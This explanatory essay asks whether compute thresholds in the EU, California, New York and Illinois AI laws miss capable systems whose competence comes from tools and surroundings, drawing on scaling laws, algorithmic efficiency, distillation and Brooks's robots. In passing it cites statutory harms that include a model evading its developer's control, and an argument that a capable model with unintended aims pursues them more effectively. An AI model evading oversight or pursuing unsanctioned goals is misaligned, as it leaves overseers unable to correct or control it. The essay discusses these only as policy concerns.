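# Do compute thresholds miss competence that comes from coupling to the environment?

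## Compute thresholds and competence that depends on surroundings

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which an AI model, or the company that trained it, faces legal duties or closer official scrutiny. Training computation is the arithmetic that the developer's computers perform while training the model. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have written such thresholds into law since 2024, largely because a developer can estimate the figure before training and outsiders have some means of checking it afterwards.

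Older research in robotics and cognitive science has shown that a machine with very simple internal control can do difficult things when it can rely on its body, tools and surroundings for part of the task. If the same holds for dangerous AI systems, a rule that counts only the computation behind the model could miss some of them. Few writers on AI law have discussed this research, so much of the argument connecting it to compute thresholds is inference from separate bodies of evidence.

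### Counting the arithmetic

The AI models these laws address are very long calculations containing adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the calculation, measures the error in the result and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the examples consist of tokens, which are fragments of text about as long as a short word.

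Every legal compute threshold is based on the total amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication. Descriptions of chips often use the same letters for operations per second, which makes the two easy to confuse. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares the amount of computation used in training to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, operations per second would be the car's speed.

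For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains where the six comes from. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four. That makes about 6N operations per token, and multiplying by the D tokens gives C = 6ND. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but this usually matters little. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

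Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a little under two thirds of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. The threshold applies to the total, regardless of how fast the developer trains the model. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip, peaks at nearly 10^15 operations per second, and training runs typically achieve between 20% and 60% of the peak. At 40%, a cluster of 16,384 H100s would complete this training run in about 11 days, and a cluster of 2,048 would take about 89.

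The example also shows why a parameter count alone is less informative than compute. Suppose the developer keeps the 70 billion parameters but trains on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The total rises to just over 10^25 FLOP, and the model crosses the European threshold. The European Commission (2025) gives real cases in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. One language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another had less than a sixth as many parameters (600 million) but was trained on 36 trillion tokens and took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1.7 times as much.

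Parameter counts also mislead when a model is sparse, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters on any one token. Erben and colleagues count only the active ones. A model with 700 billion parameters, 70 billion of them active at a time, is ten times the size of the model in the example but takes the same compute to train on the same text.

Where the rule of thumb does not fit, as with most image generators, a developer can estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One image model in the Commission's annex used 200,000 chip-hours at an assumed 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, or about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method as long as the provider believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

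Which computation counts toward the total is partly a legal choice. The Commission's guidelines count fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the computation used to generate non-public artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude the computation used to test the model or to train a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. The three American state laws count the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications by the developer.

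None of these totals includes inference compute, the computation a finished model uses when people run it. A single request uses far less compute than training, but according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the total inference compute of a widely used system can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

### The thresholds in law

Four laws use this kind of threshold, and two of them are in force as of December 2026. The table also includes the 2023 American executive order, which preceded them.

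| Rule | Training compute above | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force; duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Enacted; most provisions take effect 1 January 2027, some duties a year later |
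| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with "systemic risk". The Commission can also place a model in that class by individual decision. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the model must also be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. The 70-billion-parameter model would exceed the lower threshold by a factor of about sixty but stay below the upper one. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access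 to the market and fine their providers.

California, New York and Illinois set a threshold ten times higher, in almost identical words. The California Department of Technology's published definition, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all define a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one that is broadly trained and adaptable) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. Illinois was the last of the three, with Governor JB Pritzker signing its bill on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start of the duties to publish a safety framework and submit to outside audits.

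No federal statute sets a compute threshold. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law when Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* appeared in September 2026. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on returning to office, and his administration's later order on frontier models contains no numerical threshold. It leaves the matter to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

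Raising a compute threshold tenfold greatly reduces the number of models a law covers. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, from 12 developers. Crowell & Moring put the number above 10^26 at only a handful, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The thresholds may also change. The Commission can amend the European one, but Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that it had not committed to doing so despite pressure from experts and governments. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state's definition.

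### Controllers and their surroundings

A household thermostat shows that a system can be competent at a task with almost nothing in its control mechanism. It has one adjustable number, say 20 °C, and it switches the heating on below that temperature and off above it. Suppose the radiator can warm the room by 3 °C an hour and the room loses 1 °C an hour on a winter night. The heating will run about a third of the time. If someone opens a window and the loss doubles, it will run about two thirds of the time. Those are the proportions needed to keep the room near 20 °C, yet the thermostat neither stores nor calculates anything about the radiator, the weather or the window.

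The thermostat manages without those figures because its switch changes the room's temperature and then responds to that change. Replacing the thermostat with a timer breaks this loop and makes the easy task hard. Whoever sets the timer needs a weather forecast, an estimate of how fast the walls leak heat and a guess about the window, and any error will build up through the night with nothing to correct it.

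A system's controller is the part that turns inputs, such as sensor readings, into actions. The thermostat's controller is the switch with its one number, and an AI system's is the trained model. Coupling is a continuing loop in which the system's actions change its surroundings and those changes guide its next actions. Situated competence is ability that a system has only together with a particular body, set of tools or environment. Keeping a room at 20 °C is a situated competence of the thermostat, because the same device in a drawer can only open and close a contact.

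The limits of the thermostat's competence also lie partly outside it. If the room loses more than 3 °C an hour, no thermostat, however sophisticated, can hold the temperature, because the radiator is too weak. If an electrician mistakenly wires the same thermostat to an air conditioner, a cold room will switch the cooling on and keep it on as the room gets colder. The system then does the opposite of what its owner wanted, even though the thermostat has not changed.

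So what a system can do depends on its controller, its body or tools, and its environment. A compute threshold measures only the compute used to make the controller. The New York law comes close to including the other two when it defines an AI model as producing "outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments". But the compute figure used to determine whether the law applies is the same whether the model answers questions in a chat window or runs inside software that carries out its commands on a company's network and feeds back the results.

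### Two claims about what a threshold could miss

The thermostat example does not show that compute thresholds fail, because a thermostat is competent at only one small thing and is harmless. Extending the example to a criticism of the law requires at least one of two further claims, which need different evidence.

The first claim is that dangerous systems can have little training compute. Taken loosely, this is true but uninteresting, since a landmine controlled by a pressure plate has no training compute and nobody expects an AI law to cover it. The legislators had specific dangers in mind. The New York and Illinois texts refer to a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out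 a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. For the first claim to count against these laws, some system with a model below the compute threshold must be able to contribute to harm on that scale. A robot that walks well with a tiny controller is good evidence that some competence needs little computation. Whether the same is true of the competence needed for a cyberattack depends on how much of that work tools and surroundings can take over from the model.

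The first claim could also be true for reasons unrelated to coupling. Better training methods can produce the same ability with less compute, so a dangerous model below the threshold may just have been trained with better methods. Showing that the surroundings are responsible would require comparing performance across different surroundings.

That comparison belongs to the second claim, that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. An experimenter can test this by holding the model fixed, changing its tools, access or environment, and measuring what the whole system can do. A regulator worried about small dangerous models can lower the compute threshold, though that would also cover many harmless ones. But if the second claim is right, no threshold can separate a model's harmless uses from its dangerous ones, because its training compute is the same in every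 setting.

The second claim alone, however, does not show that a threshold misses anything. If every model that could become dangerous in some setting were above the threshold, the law would cover all of them, and its fault would be that it also burdened their harmless uses. Coupling produces a miss only if a model is below the threshold and some available setting makes it dangerous. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is below the threshold under all four laws, and attaching tools to it without further training would not increase its operation count.

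## Why training compute stands in for danger, and where the link breaks

Compute thresholds rest on the reasoning that more training compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error brings broader ability, and broader ability brings more potential for harm. The evidence is strong for the first step and weaker for the other two. Developers have also found ways to build capable models with less compute, which weakens this reasoning even for models that never use tools or control robots.

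### From compute to prediction error

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, and 5% gives 3.0. The model's loss is its average error over a large body of unfamiliar text.

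Researchers who train a series of models of different sizes by the same method find that the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. They call the curve a scaling law, and a common form of it is:

L = E + aC^(−b)

In the equation L = E + aC^(−b), L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can predict exactly what a writer will write next. The rest, aC^(−b), is error that more compute can remove, where a sets how large this part is and b sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers estimate E, a and b by fitting the equation to finished training runs.

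Suppose, using made-up but reasonable numbers, that b is 0.15, E is 1.7 and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a loss of 2.10. The removable part of the loss is then 0.40. Ten times the compute multiplies that part by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, and the loss falls to 1.98. Another tenfold increase brings it to 1.90. The second increase uses ten times as much additional compute as the first but reduces the loss by less.

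A scaling law describes one recipe, meaning one combination of model design, training data and training method. A better recipe changes the law's constants, a and b, and small changes in them have large effects on the compute needed to reach a given loss. That compute is proportional to a^(1/b), so when b is 0.15, a recipe that lowers a by 10% halves the compute.

### From prediction error to ability

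A low loss matters to a regulator only if it comes with abilities such as writing software or planning an experiment. There is some reason to expect that it does, because a model cannot reliably predict the last line of a calculation without in some sense doing the calculation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other training methods mostly make use of the intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

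*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check the link between compute and ability. It gives each of 179 models an ability figure and each of 38 benchmarks (standard tests) a difficulty figure, all chosen to fit 1,324 recorded scores. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. These figures are calculated without using compute, so they can be used to test whether ability rises with compute. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained with a single recipe, ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The average slope was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units of ability. That is a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65). However, the slope comes from only 12 models and varies between families from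 0.12 to 0.20.

A single figure also hides differences that matter for safety. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general ability predicted, and worse on one involving images. The laws are meant to address particular abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack, and these cannot be inferred from a model's loss. When OpenAI published the losses of its models in November 2026, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

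The relationship between loss and ability is not stable either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement in general ability did not speed up by a similar factor, according to an account of their analysis in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI publication 机器之心.

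### From ability to harm

Heim and Koessler (2024), who defend compute thresholds, give three reasons in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* why a more capable model should be more dangerous. First, many capabilities have both good and bad uses, so a model that can find flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or a criminal exploit them. Second, people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, which makes any failure more harmful. Third, if a model has aims that its developer did not intend, it will pursue them more effectively if it is more capable.

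These arguments are plausible, but they are not a measured curve like the scaling laws. Harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, how capable they are, and how well the targets can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler list these as considerations in setting a threshold, and describe compute as a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm.

### Compute as an initial filter

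Supporters of compute thresholds defend this imperfect measure mainly on practical grounds. A developer can easily calculate training compute and estimate it before training begins. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without learning how the customer's model works. Training with less compute to stay under the threshold is unattractive because, with the same training recipe, it produces a worse model. Compute also roughly tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts developers with small budgets.

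Other measures are closer to what regulators care about but harder to obtain. Tests of dangerous abilities need a trained model and people who know how to test it. The number of users is unknown until after release. "Effective compute" multiplies actual compute by a factor for better methods, and someone has to estimate that factor.

Heim and Koessler therefore propose compute as an inexpensive initial filter for selecting models to examine more closely. A developer whose model crosses the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. Regulators could require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as they could drop any that proved unnecessary.

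Under this arrangement, a filter can select many harmless models as long as it misses few dangerous ones. If it selects a harmless model, the developer pays for some tests and the matter can end there. But if it misses a dangerous model, the later stages cannot correct the mistake, because nobody is required to carry them out. Many large models are harmless, which only slightly weakens Heim and Koessler's case, but dangerous models below the threshold would weaken it a great deal.

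### Hooker's objections

In a 2024 critique of compute thresholds, machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that a fixed threshold could quickly become obsolete as the technology changed.

Models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ in ability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 (released in 2020) and gpt-oss-20b (released in 2025). They took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

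Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what a threshold is for and misdescribes the laws that use one. They argue that a threshold is a first filter, so it needs only a rough correlation with risk, and that crossing the one in the European law or the 2023 American order led mostly to reporting and testing. They concede that some models with little training compute could be dangerous, and suggest that other kinds of regulation would deal with part of the problem. They expect methods to improve gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust the threshold or combine it with other measures before it became obsolete. Regulators could even raise the threshold if tests showed that the models above it posed little risk.

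The point about filters is a good answer to anyone who expects compute to predict risk precisely. The answer to the objection that thresholds become obsolete is weaker, because it depends on how fast methods improve and how often legislators revise the threshold. The 10^26 figure dates from October 2023, and California's first review of it is not due until January 2027.

### Better algorithms and data

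Suppose that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every h months. If it starts at C₀, then after t months it is:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

If the training compute an ability requires starts at C₀ and halves every h, it falls to a tenth of C₀ when 2^(t/h) = 10, which gives t = h × log₂10, or about 3.3h. After that time, an ability that once required 10^26 FLOP requires only 10^25.

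Estimates of h vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper, cites an earlier analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that put it at 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute requirement falls about sixfold a year, although their figures for different Llama families ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

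The lowest estimate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), which extrapolates from small training experiments. Ho converts its result to about 2.2× a year for models trained with 10^23 FLOP. The highest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of ability.

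| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Halving time h | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.2-fold | 10.4 months | 34 months |
| Analysis of 2012–2023 models | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 28 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months |

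Epoch AI's best guess is that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 will require 10^25 by December 2027. The 80% range for that date runs from July 2027 to April 2030. Even at the older, slower rate, with the required compute halving every 8.4 months, it would fall about 23-fold over the 38 months from October 2023 to December 2026, which has serious consequences for a threshold that legislators leave unchanged.

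A single value of h is a simplification, because some improvements save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Ho, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, which corresponds to a larger b in the scaling law. If the pattern continues at much larger scales, part of the measured progress comes from developers spending more on a few good designs, and someone with a small computer would gain less from it. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, many millions of times below the legal thresholds. Ho also thinks that much of the progress comes from better training data, which the experiments did not examine.

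How much this erosion matters depends on the law's purpose. A law meant to give governments early warning of new abilities might still work, because the developers of earlier, larger models would already have tested for the abilities that later models reach with less compute. Erosion does more damage to a law meant to keep help with biological weapons out of the wrong hands, because such help is just as dangerous when many developers can provide it as when only one can, and probably harder to control.

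### Reasoning training

After pretraining, developers train a model further. In reasoning training, the model attempts problems such as mathematical exercises, usually writing out its reasoning at length. Developers reward correct answers, which makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that produced them. OpenAI brought the method to wide attention in September 2024 with its o1 models.

In a 2025 essay, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared o1 with the earlier GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. The writers estimated that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have changed the scores very little. The comparison is partly guesswork, because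 OpenAI had not published the compute figures or confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o. Some of the gain also came from the extra inference compute that o1 used to think for longer when answering.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero also went through reasoning training, and the same essay could compare the model before and after. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during that training, which used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

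Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They argued that the scaling laws described pretraining and that later stages usually added only about 1% to the compute. The American state laws do count later training, but this does little to solve the problem. If a developer spends 9 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining and another 10% on reasoning training, the total is 9.9 × 10^25, still below the state thresholds. The state laws give every operation equal weight, although the reasoning training may have contributed a large share of the model's ability to solve problems.

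Reasoning training also breaks the connection between loss and ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a general ability index, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

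| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but has a much lower ability score. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model can probably do but gives little indication of the most. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but ability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

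The pace of progress changed as well. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Heim and Koessler had expected the relationship between compute and ability to shift gradually, but one new method changed it within months. Pretraining still matters. Mowshowitz attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to later training and the shift to reasoning models, but notes that its pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

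### Distillation

A developer can also make a small model by distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 60% and another 35%, the student learns that both were reasonable, whereas the text would have shown it only one.

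An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's measured performance with 40% fewer parameters. According to Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's essay, training it took 3% of the compute used to train its teacher. If the same ratio held for a modern teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the student would take 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The student would then fall well below the European threshold despite having similar abilities to a teacher well above it. DistilBERT was a small model for analysing text, so the ratio may be quite different for current systems. But distillation is now common among leading developers, and Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

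The student's ability also depends on compute used for the teacher. A full count would include the compute used to train the student, train the teacher and run the teacher to produce the probabilities. The European guidelines leave out the teacher's training, though they do count non-public artificial training text, which took a quarter of the pretraining budget for Microsoft's phi-4. Developers may also use a lot of compute to train reward models, which are separate models that grade a system's answers during reinforcement learning. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind found that existing rules do not count that compute.

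Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability but, unlike better algorithms, does not let a developer go beyond what the best available teacher model can do. If the teacher is above the threshold, its developer at least has to test it. Whether that testing helps manage the student's risks depends on who trains the student and whether the student keeps the teacher's safeguards as well as its abilities.

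### Claude models below the threshold

All these methods suggest that old abilities will appear in models trained with less compute. New abilities may still appear first in the models with the most training compute, as writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind expected in 2025. But GPT-5 was already one sign to the contrary. It took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on further training of a smaller model, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes.

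On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people generally overestimate the compute needed to train the company's Claude models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI ability, and that some took considerably less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

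McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. He expects progress to accelerate as AI systems do more of the algorithm research, even if training runs do not grow much. Kaplan went further the same day, writing, according to 机器之心, that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The compute used in experiments that lead to a better training method does not normally count toward any one model's total.

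Anthropic had expected otherwise. In early 2025 it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. Simon Willison (2025) quoted the remark on his blog.

McCandlish did not name the models below 10^26 or give their figures. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, says McCandlish later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. A commenter there pointed out that "most" would still be accurate if the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had exceeded 10^26. It is unclear whether the totals include any teacher models, and whether any of the Claude models fell below the European threshold of 10^25. The statement also doesn't establish how much compute other companies use. McCandlish said Anthropic has no access to their figures,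 though it believes its own training is more efficient.

Even without those details, the statement is strong evidence that the state thresholds are too high for their purpose. They are meant to pick out frontier models, and a leading developer says some of its frontier models fell below them. McCandlish warned that the number alone could miss capable models, and Anthropic has favoured a lower threshold since June 2026.

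### Making a model and using one

Better algorithms, reasoning training and distillation reduce the compute needed for a model to reach a given level of ability. They do this by changing how a developer makes the model, not by coupling it to its environment. The ability is in the model's parameters, so it is present wherever the model is used, and a regulator could in principle detect it by testing the model on its own.

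Coupling changes how capable a model must be to do a task. As an invented example, suppose that breaking into a certain computer network requires an ability of 2.6 on Ho and colleagues' scale when the model has to plan the whole attack in advance, but only 2.2 when software runs each command and returns the result. At their average slope, that difference of 0.4 units corresponds to about ten times less training compute if methods stay the same. If better methods had also reduced the compute needed for any given ability tenfold, a model trained with a hundredth of the original compute could break into the network. A small model that does well with tools may therefore do so because of better methods or because of coupling, and only tests of the same model in different surroundings can distinguish the two.

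## Robots that behave competently with very simple controllers

### Simon's ant

Robots give the clearest evidence of how much a machine's competence can depend on its surroundings, because their builders know exactly what each controller contains. Much of this research started from an idea of Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence. *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), describes an ant walking home across a beach. The ant climbs a small dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to exchange information with another ant. Drawn on paper, its path is an irregular series of short lines that tend in one direction. Simon imagines showing the drawing to a friend, who might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope or of a boat sailing between islands.

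The ant has a rough sense of where home is but cannot see far, so it deals with each obstacle as it reaches it. The bends in its path come from the shape of the beach. Another small animal with the same home might well take a similar path, and so might an ant-sized machine with a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around anything it cannot cross. On a smooth beach, the same rules would produce a nearly straight path.

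Simon hypothesises that an ant is simple as a behaving system, and that its behaviour looks complex largely because its environment is complex. The ant's cells can be arbitrarily complicated, provided that a few rules are enough to reproduce its path. He adds that this simplicity makes the ant easy to trap into long detours. Research on real ants fits the hypothesis, at least at the level of the colony. Detrain and Deneubourg (2002), in *Complexity of Environment and Parsimony of Decision Rules in Insect Societies*, showed that ants using the same rules for recruiting nestmates can produce many different foraging patterns. A rule based on whether an ant can retrieve its prey accounted for changes in how the colony foraged.

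Simon then applies the hypothesis to human thinking, but he proposes counting most of a person's enormous memory as part of the environment. Treating a language model the same way would count much of what its parameters store as "environment", even though the model acquired it through training and a compute threshold includes the compute used for that training. Simon's claim about people therefore gives little support to the idea that a capable thinker needs little training. The ant is a better example for a critic of compute thresholds, because its path can be explained without assuming that the ant has a large store of knowledge.

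### Brooks's layered robot

Gat (1998) writes in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that in the mid-1980s most researchers divided a mobile robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution. The sensing system turned sonar or camera readings into a model of the world, the planner made a plan from that model, and the execution system carried it out. Such a robot can do nothing until all three parts work, and it plans badly if its model is wrong.

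Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), divided the problem by behaviour instead. He described his method, the subsumption architecture, in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). The controller has layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and adds a behaviour to those already working. Brooks's first design principle, for which he cites Simon, is that complex behaviour need not come from a complex control system.

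His robot was about 43 cm across and 76 cm high, with a ring of 12 sonar sensors that measured distance by timing echoes. The lowest layer kept it from touching anything. One module converted the sonar readings into the distances and directions of nearby objects, and another stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. A third module treated every object as if it pushed the robot away with a force that fell with the square of the distance, and added up these forces. If the combined force was large enough, the robot turned and drove in that direction.

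The next layer made the robot wander. Every ten seconds or so it generated a new heading, which it treated as another force and added to the pushes from the layer below. Suppose the heading is straight ahead with a strength of 1.25, in invented units. A wall 1 metre to the left pushes the robot to the right with a force of 1, and a box 2 metres ahead pushes it back with a force of 1/2², or 0.25. The sum is 1 unit forward and 1 unit to the right, so the robot moves off at 45° to the right. As it gets further from the wall, that push weakens and the robot turns back towards its original heading, having gone round the box without planning a route.

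Both layers could send commands to the module that turned the robot, so Brooks needed a way to settle conflicts. He ran an extra wire from the wandering layer to that module's input. A command on this wire replaced any command from the avoidance layer for a fixed period. Brooks called this suppression. If the wandering layer sent nothing, the avoidance commands got through again. The emergency stop worked throughout, and Brooks could add the wandering layer without altering the avoidance layer.

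A further layer made the robot explore. When the robot had been idle for a few seconds, this layer blocked wandering, searched for a long open space and sent headings towards its far end. These headings went through the same calculation of pushes, so obstacles still deflected the robot. The layer measured the robot's actual movement from its wheel rotation and sent new headings to correct for the detours. Brooks used sonar to find the open spaces because the camera vision software he had planned to use was unfinished.

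The robot spent a few hours moving around a laboratory and a computer room. It hit nothing, though Brooks notes that the people moving around it took care to move slowly. Two people could herd it through a doorway by walking towards it. When someone stepped in front of it during exploration, it made a detour and still reached its goal. Sometimes a sonar error gave it a goal on the far side of a wall. It then stopped where the pull of the goal balanced the push of the wall. After a few idle seconds the exploring layer started a new search, so the robot recovered without any program to diagnose the error.

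None of this required a central map. The avoidance layer used only the latest sonar readings, which new ones soon replaced. If someone moves a chair, a stored map is wrong until the robot updates it, whereas the next echo comes from the chair's new position. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) states the principle as "the world is its own best model".

Brooks's 1986 plan had eight levels of competence, and the fourth was to build a map and plan routes with it. The highest levels involved reasoning about objects and changing plans to suit their behaviour. He had completed only the two lowest levels and part of the third, exploration, and a computer in another part of the laboratory did most of the robot's processing. The robot is therefore good evidence that a machine can get around a room without a central plan, but weaker evidence of how small a controller can be.

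### Herbert and Genghis

The later MIT robots carried their controllers on board, and some were tiny. Brooks describes two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, that avoided obstacles, wandered and followed moving objects using a single chip with 256 logic gates. A 50-gram robot called Squirt hid in dark corners and, after a noise stopped, came out towards its source. Squirt's whole program took up 1,300 bytes, about as much as a page of text.

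Herbert, a larger robot with an arm, wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Jonathan Connell wrote its behaviours. Thirty infrared sensors kept Herbert clear of furniture and walls while a laser scanner measured distances in front of it. When the scanner detected a can-like shape, the robot drove until its arm was lined up with the can. The can-finding program sent no message to the arm. The arm's programs monitored the wheels and began to move the arm when the wheels stopped. Sensors on the hand then located the can and guided the two fingers to either side of it. When the can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed, which made the arm pull back.

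Each action left the robot and the can in a position that triggered the next action, so Herbert needed no stored sequence of steps. This also made it adaptable. If someone placed a can directly between its fingers, the hand grasped it and the arm retracted as usual. But the hand would presumably also have closed on a pen or a finger, since the beam could not distinguish them from a can.

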